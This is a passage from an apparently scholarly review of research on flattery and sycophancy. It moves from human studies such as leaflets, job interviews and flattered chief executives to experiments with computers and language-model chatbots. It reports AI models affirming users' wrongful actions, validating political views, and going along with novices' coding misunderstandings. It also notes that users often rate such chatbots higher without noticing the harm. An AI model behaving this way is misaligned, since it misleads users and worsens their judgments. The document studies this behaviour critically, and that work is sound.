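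Memory is another possible explanation for the delayed result. A compliment might make a leaflet easier to remember, and people may prefer a shop they remember to one they have forgotten. Testing a leaflet that is memorable for another reason, such as a good joke, would help separate the effects of memory and warmth.

The size of the difference is uncertain too. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* reports that one of the leaflet studies had 55 students. If the coupon experiment had 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from about 1 point to about 51.

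Still, the result suggests that asking users later may not correct for flattery. Suppose the café owner has doubts about the word "brilliant" when they first read it. Three days later, they might remember a pleasant conversation but not the doubts, so a delayed survey could produce a higher score than an immediate one. A delay should help only if the owner learns something informative in the meantime, such as that the bank has refused the loan.

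### Bad news about the flatterer

Chan and Sengupta also tested whether the warm reaction would last after participants read about the store's disadvantages, such as a limited range of clothes and high prices. Participants' explicit attitudes became less favourable, but the positive implicit attitudes that the flattery had created did not.

This is evidence that the warm reaction is durable, but the criticism was unrelated to the compliment. High prices don't show that the store was wrong about the reader's taste or that it sent everyone the same words. For the café owner, the equivalent would be reading that the assistant is slow and its subscription too expensive. An accountant's detailed criticism of the plan would be much more damaging, because it would show that the praise was wrong. We can't tell from the leaflet experiments whether a warm reaction can survive that kind of evidence.

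### Who is easiest to flatter

Before showing participants the leaflet, Chan and Sengupta asked some of them to write about a trait they valued in themselves. The flattery then had no effect on these participants' implicit attitudes to the store. Others wrote about a part of their personality they would like to change, and the flattery affected them more strongly.

This fits self-enhancement theory well, since people who feel bad about themselves need a compliment more than people who already feel good. It also helps answer a reasonable objection to the five-second measure, that people in a hurry might give kinder answers about anything. If hurry were the whole explanation, what participants wrote beforehand shouldn't have mattered.

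The result doesn't necessarily conflict with self-verification theory, which predicts that people with a poor opinion of themselves will be uneasy with praise. Writing about a fault for a few minutes may lower someone's mood without changing their settled view of themselves. A compliment about their fashion sense also doesn't contradict what they wrote if the fault was impatience. People may welcome praise in one area because they feel bad about another.

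### Envy among people who overhear a compliment

*Observing flattery*, a later paper by Chan and Sengupta, gives reasons to doubt that observers judge flattery accurately and only recipients are biased. Participants observed a salesperson praising another customer's dress sense. The researchers were particularly interested in praise given after a purchase, when the salesperson no longer had a sale to win and the compliment seemed sincere. Earlier research implied that observers would not object to such praise.

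Observers' quick reactions to the flattery were negative. HKUST reports that they were more negative when the flattered customer was similar to the observer, which is when envy tends to be strongest. Observers felt benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves, if the compliment seemed sincere, and malicious envy, which makes people want to harm the person they envy, if it seemed insincere. Both kinds frustrated observers, which led them to dislike the salesperson and the flattered customer. These effects did not appear when observers had time to think.

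Some of observers' coolness towards flatterers may therefore come from envy rather than insight into the flatterers' motives. Envy matters most when the observer and the recipient are rivals. *‘I disdain the company of flatterers!’*, a study of employees, links seeing a colleague ingratiate themselves to ostracising that colleague. It draws on social comparison theory, which holds that people judge themselves against others. A paid rater has little cause to envy a stranger's business plan, so envy should contribute less to a rater's severity towards flattery than to a co-worker's.

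In the last of Chan and Sengupta's experiments on observers, a delay again helped the flatterer. Participants who had observed flattery were more willing to buy a stylish, expensive pair of jeans rather than a cheaper, less stylish pair, especially after some time had passed. Buying the jeans helped them to feel fashionable themselves. Chan and Sengupta suggest that after the delay, the participants' initial hostility towards the salesperson no longer affected the decision.

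### Leaders who fall for flattery

Rogers and colleagues asked what observers think of someone who gives in to flattery. In a pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore, 69% had seen a co-worker flatter their leader. Of those, 39% had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, often a pay rise or help with a promotion, and 39% thought the leader hadn't realised the compliments were meant to win favours.

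In their first main experiment, 181 academics read a scenario in which a doctoral student looking for a job flatters a senior faculty member, then asks them to comment on a research statement and put in a good word with the hiring committee. Half the participants read that the faculty member agreed, and the other half read that the faculty member refused.

The second experiment made the favour matter to its 164 adult participants. Each prepared a one-minute presentation, believing they were competing with someone else for a $10 bonus. They then saw a message in which their supposed competitor told the experimenter, "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. The experimenter either gave the tips or declined.

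The table compares people's judgments of the leader who granted the favour with their judgments of the leader who refused, again in Cohen's d.

| Judgment | Academics reading a scenario | Competitors in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's naivety | Higher (0.42) | Higher (0.56) |
| Leader's competence | Lower (0.49) | No clear difference (0.05) |
| Leader's warmth | Higher (1.47) | Higher (0.43) |
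| Fairness of academia or the laboratory | Lower (0.65) | Lower (0.84) |
| Willingness to do another study with the experimenter | Not measured | Lower (0.52) |

Both leaders in each experiment received the same flattery, so the differences come from how they responded. Some of the damage in the laboratory may have had little to do with flattery, since people dislike an experimenter who secretly helps their rival, whatever the reason. Observers also didn't see the leaders as very naive. On a naivety scale from 1 to 7, the academics gave the obliging faculty member an average of 2.44 and the one who refused 1.91. In a supplementary study, Rogers and colleagues found that people expect leaders to be much less naive than the average person, which makes a small lapse more noticeable.

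Observers thought unfamiliar leaders who granted a flatterer a favour were naive, but also saw them as much warmer, because granting a favour is kind. Established leaders gained no warmth in later experiments in the series, possibly because observers who know a leader well are also more aware of who loses from the favour. This resembles the difference between a short-run rating and a longer-run judgment, although here the change is in how observers see the person who rewards flattery, not in how recipients see the flatterer.

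### Samples and replications

The evidence is strongest for the gap between recipients and observers, which appears in Gordon's pooled studies, in Vonk's experiments and, two decades after Gordon, in Peck and Levashina's meta-analysis of interviews. The delayed coupon choice has much less support. It seems that no other team has published a replication, and the similar result with the jeans comes from the same two researchers. Rogers and colleagues repeated most of their own findings, but the loss of perceived competence in their first experiment did not reappear directly in the second.

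Student samples and laboratory settings may bias results in opposite directions. Peck and Levashina found that people in the labour market were better than students at making a good impression in interviews, so experiments with student ingratiators may underestimate what a skilled flatterer can do. They also found somewhat stronger effects in the laboratory than in the field, which suggests that laboratory experiments overestimate how well these tactics work elsewhere.

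The kind of praise may matter more than the kind of participant. A leaflet that tells every reader they have impeccable style offers vague praise that few events could disprove. The assistant has read the café plan, so it can praise specifics such as the choice of street or the idea of opening at six for commuters. Specific praise should arouse less suspicion than the leaflet did, so it might raise the first rating more. It is also easier to disprove, because the owner will find out within weeks whether commuters come in at six.

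## Whether repeated flattery wears out between people

Hardly any researchers have studied flattery between people beyond the first compliment, and most have focused more on what flatterers gain than on how flattery affects the recipient. Ithai Stern, who worked on a study of flattered chief executives, said there had been little earlier research on the recipient (Kellogg School of Management, 2012).

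Nobody seems to have tested directly whether repeated flattery between people lowers trust, by asking the same people at intervals how much they trust someone who keeps flattering them. The nearest evidence comes from a few experiments on sequences of praise, a few on excessive ingratiation, and surveys of company boards.

Continued flattery could go wrong for the café owner in three ways. The compliments might stop giving pleasure, even if the owner still believes them. The owner might stop believing them and doubt the assistant's other statements as well. Or the owner might keep enjoying and believing them, and sign a bad lease because of them without realizing it.

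Repeated flattery is commonly said to erode trust, but it could also become less pleasant or do harm that goes unnoticed. These three effects would show up quite differently in ratings of AI assistants. If flattery became less pleasant, users should give lower scores to single replies. If they stopped trusting it, their scores might not fall, because people can enjoy praise that they don't believe. Unnoticed harm would leave ratings unchanged, at least until the user worked out what had caused the trouble.

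### Praise that follows criticism

In 1965, Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder published the best-known experiment on repeated praise. Eighty women at the University of Minnesota each had seven short conversations with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. After each conversation, the participant overheard the student describe her to the experimenter. The descriptions were positive throughout, negative throughout, or changed from one to the other. At the end, participants rated how much they liked the student on a scale from −10 to +10.

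| What the participant overheard | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Criticism, then praise | 7.67 |
| Praise throughout | 6.42 |
| Criticism throughout | 2.52 |
| Praise, then criticism | 0.87 |

Participants liked the evaluator who moved from criticism to praise 1.25 points more than the one who praised them throughout, although the first had paid them fewer compliments. Aronson and Linder offered several explanations. One was that criticism makes people anxious, so the praise that follows brings relief as well as pleasure. Another was that an evaluator who has been critical seems discerning, which makes the later praise worth more. The teaching page *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction* adds that people find it especially rewarding to win over someone who had a bad first impression of them. Of these explanations, only the one about discernment has much to do with trust.

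According to the reference entry *gain-loss theory of interpersonal attraction*, increases and decreases in someone's rewarding behaviour affect us more than a constant level does. People should therefore like a former admirer even less than a constant critic. The former admirer did receive a lower average rating, 0.87 compared with 2.52 for the constant critic, but the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance.

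Aronson and Linder's experiment doesn't establish that constant praise wears out, because they measured liking only once, after the last conversation. The constant admirer still scored 6.42 out of a possible 10. To find out whether the praise had lost any force, they would have needed a group who heard only one or two compliments. Finkel and Baumeister, in *Attraction and Rejection*, describe the question as whether people are more attracted to those who grow to like them than to those who have liked them from the beginning. People could prefer those who grow to like them even if constant praise never lost its effect.

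Unlike the praise in a shop leaflet, this praise also had no obvious ulterior motive, because participants thought they were overhearing a private opinion.

The advantage of praise after criticism may not be reliable either. Koller (1991), in *The low robustness of the gain effect of interpersonal attraction*, gave people either two positive evaluations or a negative one followed by a positive one, and varied how credible the evaluator seemed. The advantage did not appear in liking for the evaluator, in how correct the evaluations seemed, or in how far they seemed to depend on the person being evaluated.

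The missing effect on correctness is harder to reconcile with theories of flattery. If criticism makes an evaluator look discerning, later praise from that evaluator should seem more accurate. Discounting theory also predicts this, but Koller's participants showed no such effect. The idea remains unsettled, since this is only one failed test and the supporting 1.25-point difference comes from groups of about 20 people.

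### A compliment every day

Research on ordinary kindness provides better evidence on whether the pleasure of compliments fades. In *Kind words do not become tired words* (2020), the psychologists Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley asked people how someone would react to a series of compliments. People expected each compliment to feel less positive and less sincere than the one before.

In one experiment, people who received one compliment a day for a week got a similar lift in mood each day, according to EHS Careers' *Compliments boost morale. So why do we hold back?* The article compares the need for recognition to hunger, which returns even if a person ate well the day before.

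This counts against the expectation that habituation quickly spoils flattery. The common summary may sound so plausible partly because most people share the intuition that praise loses its effect with repetition and rarely have occasion to check it.

The comparison with hunger also suggests a limit, since people who eat every day still get full during a meal. A café owner who works with an assistant all afternoon might hear twenty compliments in one sitting, and a week of daily compliments doesn't show how the twentieth would feel. The experiment also concerned kind words, with no flatterer seeking a favour, and a better mood doesn't show that people trusted the person being kind to them.

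In Kwang and Swann's review, by contrast, some couples came to prefer accurate feedback. This is probably the closest that research on relationships comes to showing that people tire of flattery. But a person can want more accurate feedback from a spouse without trusting that spouse any less.

### Too much at once

There is better evidence that ingratiation can backfire when someone overdoes it on a single occasion. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Baron reported an experiment in which men and women interviewed female applicants for an entry-level management job. The applicants were working for Baron, who varied whether they gave off many positive nonverbal signals and whether they wore a popular perfume.

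Baron predicted that either tactic alone would raise an applicant's ratings, but that using both would make her seem manipulative. The results supported both predictions. Men reacted more negatively to the combination than women did, and the tactics also affected how well interviewers remembered what applicants had told them.

Since either tactic worked alone, interviewers can't have found friendliness or perfume suspicious in itself. A natural explanation from attribution theory is that a friendly manner could simply mean the applicant is friendly, but several agreeable touches together start to look planned.

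The Association for Psychological Science's *How Much is Too Much Bragging on A Resume?* describes a similar pattern in job applications. In mock hiring exercises, a medium amount of ingratiation or self-promotion made applicants look more attractive or better suited to the job, while too much self-promotion seemed disingenuous. But that penalty was for self-promotion rather than ingratiation, and in Gordon's averages self-promotion does harm even when it isn't excessive. Wang and colleagues' field studies are more relevant because the supervisors in them were more suspicious of blatant ingratiation.

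All of this concerns the amount of ingratiation, and too much can put people off within minutes. Suppose an assistant calls a café owner's plan brilliant, agrees with the sales forecast, professes excitement and apologizes at length for a punctuation error, all in one reply. The owner may well click the thumbs-down. Quick ratings should therefore detect crude flattery fairly well. A company that trains on them may remove the crude flattery but keep the moderate kind, which is harder to notice and so might take longer to wear out.

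### Flattery and board seats

Company boards let researchers study flattery among people who deal with one another for years. James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed managers and directors about their behavior towards chief executives, many of whom also sat on other companies' boards. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) summarizes their finding that people who ingratiated themselves more with a chief executive were much more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another board.

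A recommendation is better evidence of trust than a thumbs-up, because chief executives who recommend someone incompetent will have to sit in meetings with that person and with colleagues who remember who made the recommendation. It still isn't a measure of trust, since the norm of reciprocity would also lead a chief executive to return a compliment with a favour, whatever they thought of the flatterer's honesty.

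These flatterers were skilful. They often began by mentioning something they shared with the chief executive, such as a political party or religious organization, or phrased the compliment as a request for advice. Even flatterers of average skill received more recommendations when they flattered more, and skilful flatterers gained more still. Park and colleagues mention no level at which further flattery began to reduce support for the flatterer.

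### Chief executives who changed course too late

Park and colleagues then studied how the flattery affected the chief executives. In January 2001 they sent surveys to the heads of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million, and their final sample included 451 chief executives. They also surveyed managers and directors who dealt with these chief executives, mostly at other companies, and 3,135 replied.

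The researchers asked the managers and directors how often they had flattered the chief executive in the past year. On average, they had paid 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy, and had agreed 3.31 times with a view they didn't fully share. Some praise was selective rather than false. One manager had congratulated a chief executive on leading a company through a difficult period without mentioning that conditions were improving across the industry.

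The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership with the ratings that the managers and directors gave them in the survey. They then tracked whether each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using figures such as advertising and research spending, debt, and the range of markets it served.

Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident. When their companies did worse than competitors, overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy. Poor performance then tended to persist, and boards became more likely to dismiss them. At companies already performing badly, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%, for example from 10% to about 16%.

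The first link in this chain is modest. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was .24, so flattery accounted for about 6% of the variation. The researchers also didn't assign flatterers at random, and conceited people may attract them. The results held when the researchers controlled for chief executives' overconfidence the year before, which they could do for 313 of them, and when they separately controlled for narcissism. Something they didn't measure could still explain part of the pattern.

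### Why bad news did not expose the flattery

Park and colleagues tested whether the flattered chief executives had simply never heard that anything was wrong. They counted how often the executives' colleagues had given them negative information about performance, competitors or how the company was carrying out its strategy. Heavily flattered chief executives received about as much bad news as the others.

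In the Bayesian account of lost trust, praise for poor work exposes a flatterer only if the recipient can tell that the work is poor. Park and colleagues argue that overconfident chief executives blame bad results on the economy, or on subordinates for carrying out a good strategy badly. Similarly, a café owner who has heard for months that the plan is brilliant can blame the lack of customers on roadworks. The flattery has then made the owner less able to learn from the evidence that should have exposed it.

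Colleagues' private ratings of chief executives' judgment confirm that the praise was uninformative. The correlation between these ratings and the amount of flattery each executive received was −.03. The executives had noticed the compliments, since their own counts closely matched the flatterers', but they couldn't see that the weaker strategists among them were getting just as many.

Repetition may have made the praise more believable. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people examine a message less critically when they have already heard it from others, particularly if it reflects well on them, and that they overestimate how widely others share the opinion. A chief executive who hears the same compliment from six directors may count it as six independent judgments, even though all six want the same favour. A café owner could make a similar mistake by taking the plan to a second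 AI assistant, if both assistants praise every plan.

But each flatterer in the survey exaggerated only three or four times a year on average, and an assistant can do that in one morning. The chief executives heard the same message over and over, but from many people. We can't tell from the survey whether they would have kept believing one person who repeated it every day.

Who gave the flattery probably mattered too. Favourable press coverage was no longer linked to a chief executive's reluctance to change strategy once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues. The researchers suggest that chief executives respect other business leaders more than journalists. If so, flattery from an assistant should do the most damage to users who regard it as an expert.

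### Whether the chief executives trusted their flatterers

The study has no measure of how far chief executives trusted the people who flattered them. Their overconfidence suggests that they believed at least some of the praise, but less strongly than it appears to, because the delayed coupon choices in Chan and Sengupta's work suggest that flattery can keep working on people who saw through it at the time. A chief executive might also have stopped trusting a director but kept the inflated self-opinion that the director helped to create.

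Park and colleagues' results are consistent with trust staying intact while decisions got worse, and show no sign that trust collapsed. They also show that the harm can take years to appear. The researchers measured flattery during 2000, strategic change over the following two years and performance two years after that, and they followed dismissals until 2007. A survey of satisfied chief executives in 2001 would have missed nearly all of the harm.

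Flattery can also harm recipients in ways that are hard for them to see. Rogers and colleagues point out that leaders who grant a flatterer a favour enjoy the flatterer's good opinion at once, while the harms are indirect and uncertain. For instance, onlookers who think the leader naive are unlikely to say so.

Westphal and other colleagues studied managers who criticised their chief executives to journalists. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* reports that press coverage was more negative about chief executives whose managers admitted doing this, and warns bosses that their keenest flatterer could be the worst offender. White male managers were more likely to do it when their boss was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. Westphal suggested that they felt such a boss deserved the flattery less. An assistant presumably doesn't resent the people it flatters, so this harm shouldn't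 carry over.

### Which outcome each study supports

| Evidence | Outcome it supports |
|---|---|
| Aronson and Linder's overheard evaluations | Fading pleasure, but only weakly, because they measured liking once |
| Koller's test of the same effect | None of the three |
| Zhao and Epley's daily compliments | None; counts against fading pleasure at one compliment a day |
| Baron's job interviews | Lost trust, caused by excess on one occasion |
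| The résumé exercises | Lost trust, caused by too much boasting |
| Westphal and Stern's board recommendations | None; hard to square with a general loss of trust |
| Park and colleagues' chief executives | Unnoticed harm |
| Rogers and colleagues' observers | Unnoticed harm to the recipient's reputation |

Research on long-running relationships best supports the view that flattery harms recipients without their noticing, although most of this research comes from one group studying an unusual set of people. The evidence that recipients lose trust in a flatterer comes from single encounters. No study reviewed here shows a recipient who trusted a flatterer at first and then stopped because the flattery continued.

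That could be because it rarely happens, or because researchers have seldom looked. Park and colleagues sent chief executives a follow-up survey every year and could easily have added a question about trust in each flatterer. Researchers could also ask this question in trials where people use an AI assistant for several weeks, comparing each user's answers at the beginning and end.

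## One-session experiments with computers and chatbots that praise or agree

Experiments with machines come closer to the café owner's situation than experiments between people do, although most of them also finish within an hour or two. In most of the machine experiments, people liked a computer or chatbot that praised them or took their side. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the alternative in some experiments and less in others.

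### Praise from early computers

Later researchers built on an experiment that Fogg and Nass (1997) reported in *Silicon sycophants*. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a shared task. One group received sincere praise, a second received praise that they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and a third received generic feedback.

Compared with the generic group, the flattered group felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass's flattered participants responded like this even though they already knew the praise was empty. That makes the experiment a harder test of discounting than a shop leaflet, whose readers have to work out for themselves that the compliment is empty.

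With about 14 people in each group, however, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference between sincere praise and flattery, of roughly one standard deviation. It could easily have missed a moderately weaker effect of flattery. The results also cover mood, liking and perceived quality, but not whether people believed what the computer told them.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, found an important difference by repeating a 1986 experiment by Meyer, Mittag and Engler with computers in place of the human evaluators. The 1986 experiment had shown that praise from a person can imply a low opinion of your ability, and criticism a high one. If a teacher praises you for an easy task, you may conclude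 that the teacher doesn't think you are very able, and if the teacher criticises you for failing a hard one, you may conclude that they expected more of you.

People responded to the computer's praise and blame, but they took it at "face value" and didn't seem to look for intentions behind it. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) adds that they welcomed praise even for succeeding at easy tasks. An accountant who congratulated the café owner on adding up a column of figures might offend her. The same compliment from software might please her, so she would lose one of the usual hints that praise is undeserved.

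This may no longer hold. People in 2006 had little reason to think a simple text program had formed a view of their ability. An assistant that has just discussed a user's lease in detail may seem to have formed one, so users might give its compliments more weight. Mishra expects newer systems to be more persuasive because they can fit the praise to the person.

### Liked more and believed less

In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee (2008) reports an experiment that measured belief as well as liking. People played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, and others also received praise for their performance. Lee also varied whether the computer communicated through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech.

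Flattery improved people's impressions of the computer and its performance, but only among women and only with text and a cartoon character. It also made people more suspicious about whether the computer's feedback was valid and less willing to adopt its suggestions. Both the improved impressions and the suspicion appeared within one short game.

*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) reports the same split. People found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they doubted its claims more and were more likely to dismiss its answer. The doubts disappeared when people had to do a second task at the same time, as Campbell and Kirmani's account of persuasion knowledge predicts.

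Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain this way. In it, people who were less inclined to reason things through accepted fewer of the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, while more analytical people showed no such tendency. If suspicion required careful thought, the analytical people should have been the suspicious ones. Perhaps some people distrust flatterers as a rule of thumb.

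Recent work suggests that liking and belief still diverge, as they did in the earlier experiments with trivia machines. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes research suggesting that users may like a more personable AI system but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. In *When Flattery Backfires*, an experiment with 167 people, a brand's AI agent recommended products. Flattery made the agent seem warmer but less authentic, and both impressions affected what people thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy. A company that measured only warmth would have missed the loss of perceived authenticity.

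### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The most detailed evidence about language models comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They study "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, telling them they did what was right for them contradicts what they said but still flatters them.

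The researchers first measured how often 11 models affirmed users' actions. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each model, they considered only the replies that explicitly affirmed or explicitly declined to affirm the user's action, and calculated the share that affirmed it.

| Material | Items | Humans who affirmed | Models that affirmed, on average |
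|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the rate for general advice as 48% higher than the human rate. They appear to mean percentage points, which gives the table's figure of about 87%. They report that, across all the material, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

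These rates leave out the many replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced a reply that counted. The human standard may also be stricter than a friend's would be. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and both groups have an audience to entertain. The figures also describe an earlier generation of assistants, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family.

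The effects on people depend less on which models were current. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In each one, a chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done.

- In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from Reddit, and read a reply. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like.
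- In the second, 801 people did the same with the neutral replies, but some believed that a person had written them.
- In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

The table gives the estimated difference that sycophancy made, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
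|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies from the model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

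Sycophancy raised every measure a company would be likely to collect. The confidence interval for the quality ratings in the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference of 0.46 is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.33, close to Gordon's average of 0.31 for flattery between people. If side-by-side choices followed the same pattern, people would choose the sycophantic reply about 59 times in 100, and the reward formula would score it about 0.36 points higher. These last two figures are only rough estimates, because no participant in these experiments compared two replies.

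The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they are less informative about flattery than the table suggests. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The gap of 0.46 could mean people rewarded the chatbot that took their side, or punished the one that told them they had behaved badly. A company comparing a flattering assistant with a civil one might find a smaller difference.

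People trusted advice less if they thought an AI system, rather than a person, had written it, but the advice changed their view of the dispute just as much. Sycophancy predicted people's judgments better than personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did. It had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. In their comments, participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

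### Which chatbots seem biased

The same mistake about objectivity is starker in political conversations. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants thought that chatbots that validated their views were unbiased and that chatbots that challenged their views were highly biased.

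This makes sense if people judge bias by distance from their own opinion. Someone who thinks their view of gun control is correct will see a chatbot that disputes it as partisan and one that shares it as accurate, so they have no reason to discount the agreement. Sycophantic assistants would then score higher on a survey question about fairness, even though the company meant the question as a check on sycophancy.

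Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them, which is better evidence of preference than a stated intention to return. Brief conversations with these chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened participants' belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

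Rathje and colleagues then separated a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided presentation of facts from its validation of the user. The one-sided facts explained why people became more extreme and more certain, while the validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation. A company could therefore delete every "great point" from its assistant's replies, see its enjoyment ratings fall, and still have an assistant that makes people overconfident. Conversely, a café owner might enjoy some encouragement alongside a complete account of the risks without being harmed by it.

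### Where an ordinary chatbot falls

Most of these experiments compare chatbots that researchers have pushed towards agreement or disagreement. In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) also included a popular model with its default behaviour. Jason Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes the experiment's design and results. Each of 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with the default model, a chatbot that validated their thinking, or one that challenged it.

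People who talked to the validating chatbot were more attracted to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as signs of greater mental effort.

Which chatbot rates higher therefore depends on whether people are asked if they enjoyed the conversation, which favours the validating chatbot, or if they learned anything, which favours the challenging one. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify which question the user is answering. Hall and Hart also didn't measure what participants went on to do about their relationships, so their results don't show whether people who felt they had learned something made better decisions.

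The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and mental effort. Hall and Hart are mainly interested in what this implies about human preferences, but it also bears on Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which lacked a neutral condition. If people like a default assistant about as much as a validating one, then more validation would raise ratings only slightly, and most of the difference in ratings is between assistants that challenge users and assistants that don't. However, the default assistant may already be sycophantic, in which case it is no more neutral than the validating one.

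### Novices who blamed themselves

Quarrels and political questions have no answer key, so users can hardly catch a chatbot in a mistake about them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the harm from sycophancy could be measured. The study asked 24 undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, to repair two programs that trained a model to make predictions, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

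Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model first identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this on. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the misunderstanding, while the other had no special instructions and tended to correct it. The two gave similar answers to questions that contained no misunderstanding.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students asked both chatbots about as many misguided questions and relied on both about equally, but the sycophantic one sent them further in the wrong direction. One student using it spent several turns fixing code unrelated to the problem.

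Students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a difference, 12 of the 24 said no and another five mentioned only things such as formatting or depth of explanation, so 71% missed the sycophancy. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference in ratings, but it should have shown a fall in trust as large as the fall in performance.

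The students had evidence that something was wrong, since they could check on their screens how well the program was predicting. They rated their improvement as smaller with the sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed themselves. One thought they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. These are natural explanations for a beginner, and they keep blame off the chatbot. The flattered chief executives in Park and colleagues' research blamed subordinates or the economy, which also protected the flatterers' reputations.

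Honesty could even lower a user's trust in a chatbot. One student believed that a program with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely to handle new ones well. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated that chatbot low on reliability, because it had insisted on a problem the student didn't think existed.

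The interviews show that people's general opinions of flattery predict little about their ratings. Twelve students described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves in order to agree, and one said agreement made them so wary that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others found a friendly tone encouraging.

### A friendly manner and a change of opinion

Two experiments seem to contradict all this, because their papers conclude that sycophancy lowered trust. The first, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), varied what a chatbot said separately from how it said it. In it, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview. After the participant had given an opinion, it either kept presenting both sides or changed its stance to match. Its tone was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's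 an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

The researchers then asked whether the chatbot had seemed artificial or insincere, or had seemed to be pretending to please. They reversed the answers to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| | Kept presenting both sides | Changed its stance to match the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement seemed most authentic without compliments and least authentic with them. Similarly, Baron's job interviewers accepted friendliness or perfume alone but not both together. Compliments probably make people suspect an ulterior motive for the agreement. A neutral chatbot that comes round to your opinion may seem to have been convinced by your argument, but if it also admires your thoughtfulness, it seems to want something from you.

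Participants' comments fit this explanation. One man whose neutral chatbot had changed its stance thought it agreed because "I was making good points" and denied that its programming was the reason, although its instructions were to agree with him. Another man, who used the complimentary version, called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man.

The evidence is weaker for trust than for authenticity. Sun and Wang didn't report average trust in the four conditions. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that combining compliments with agreement lowered trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which raised trust.

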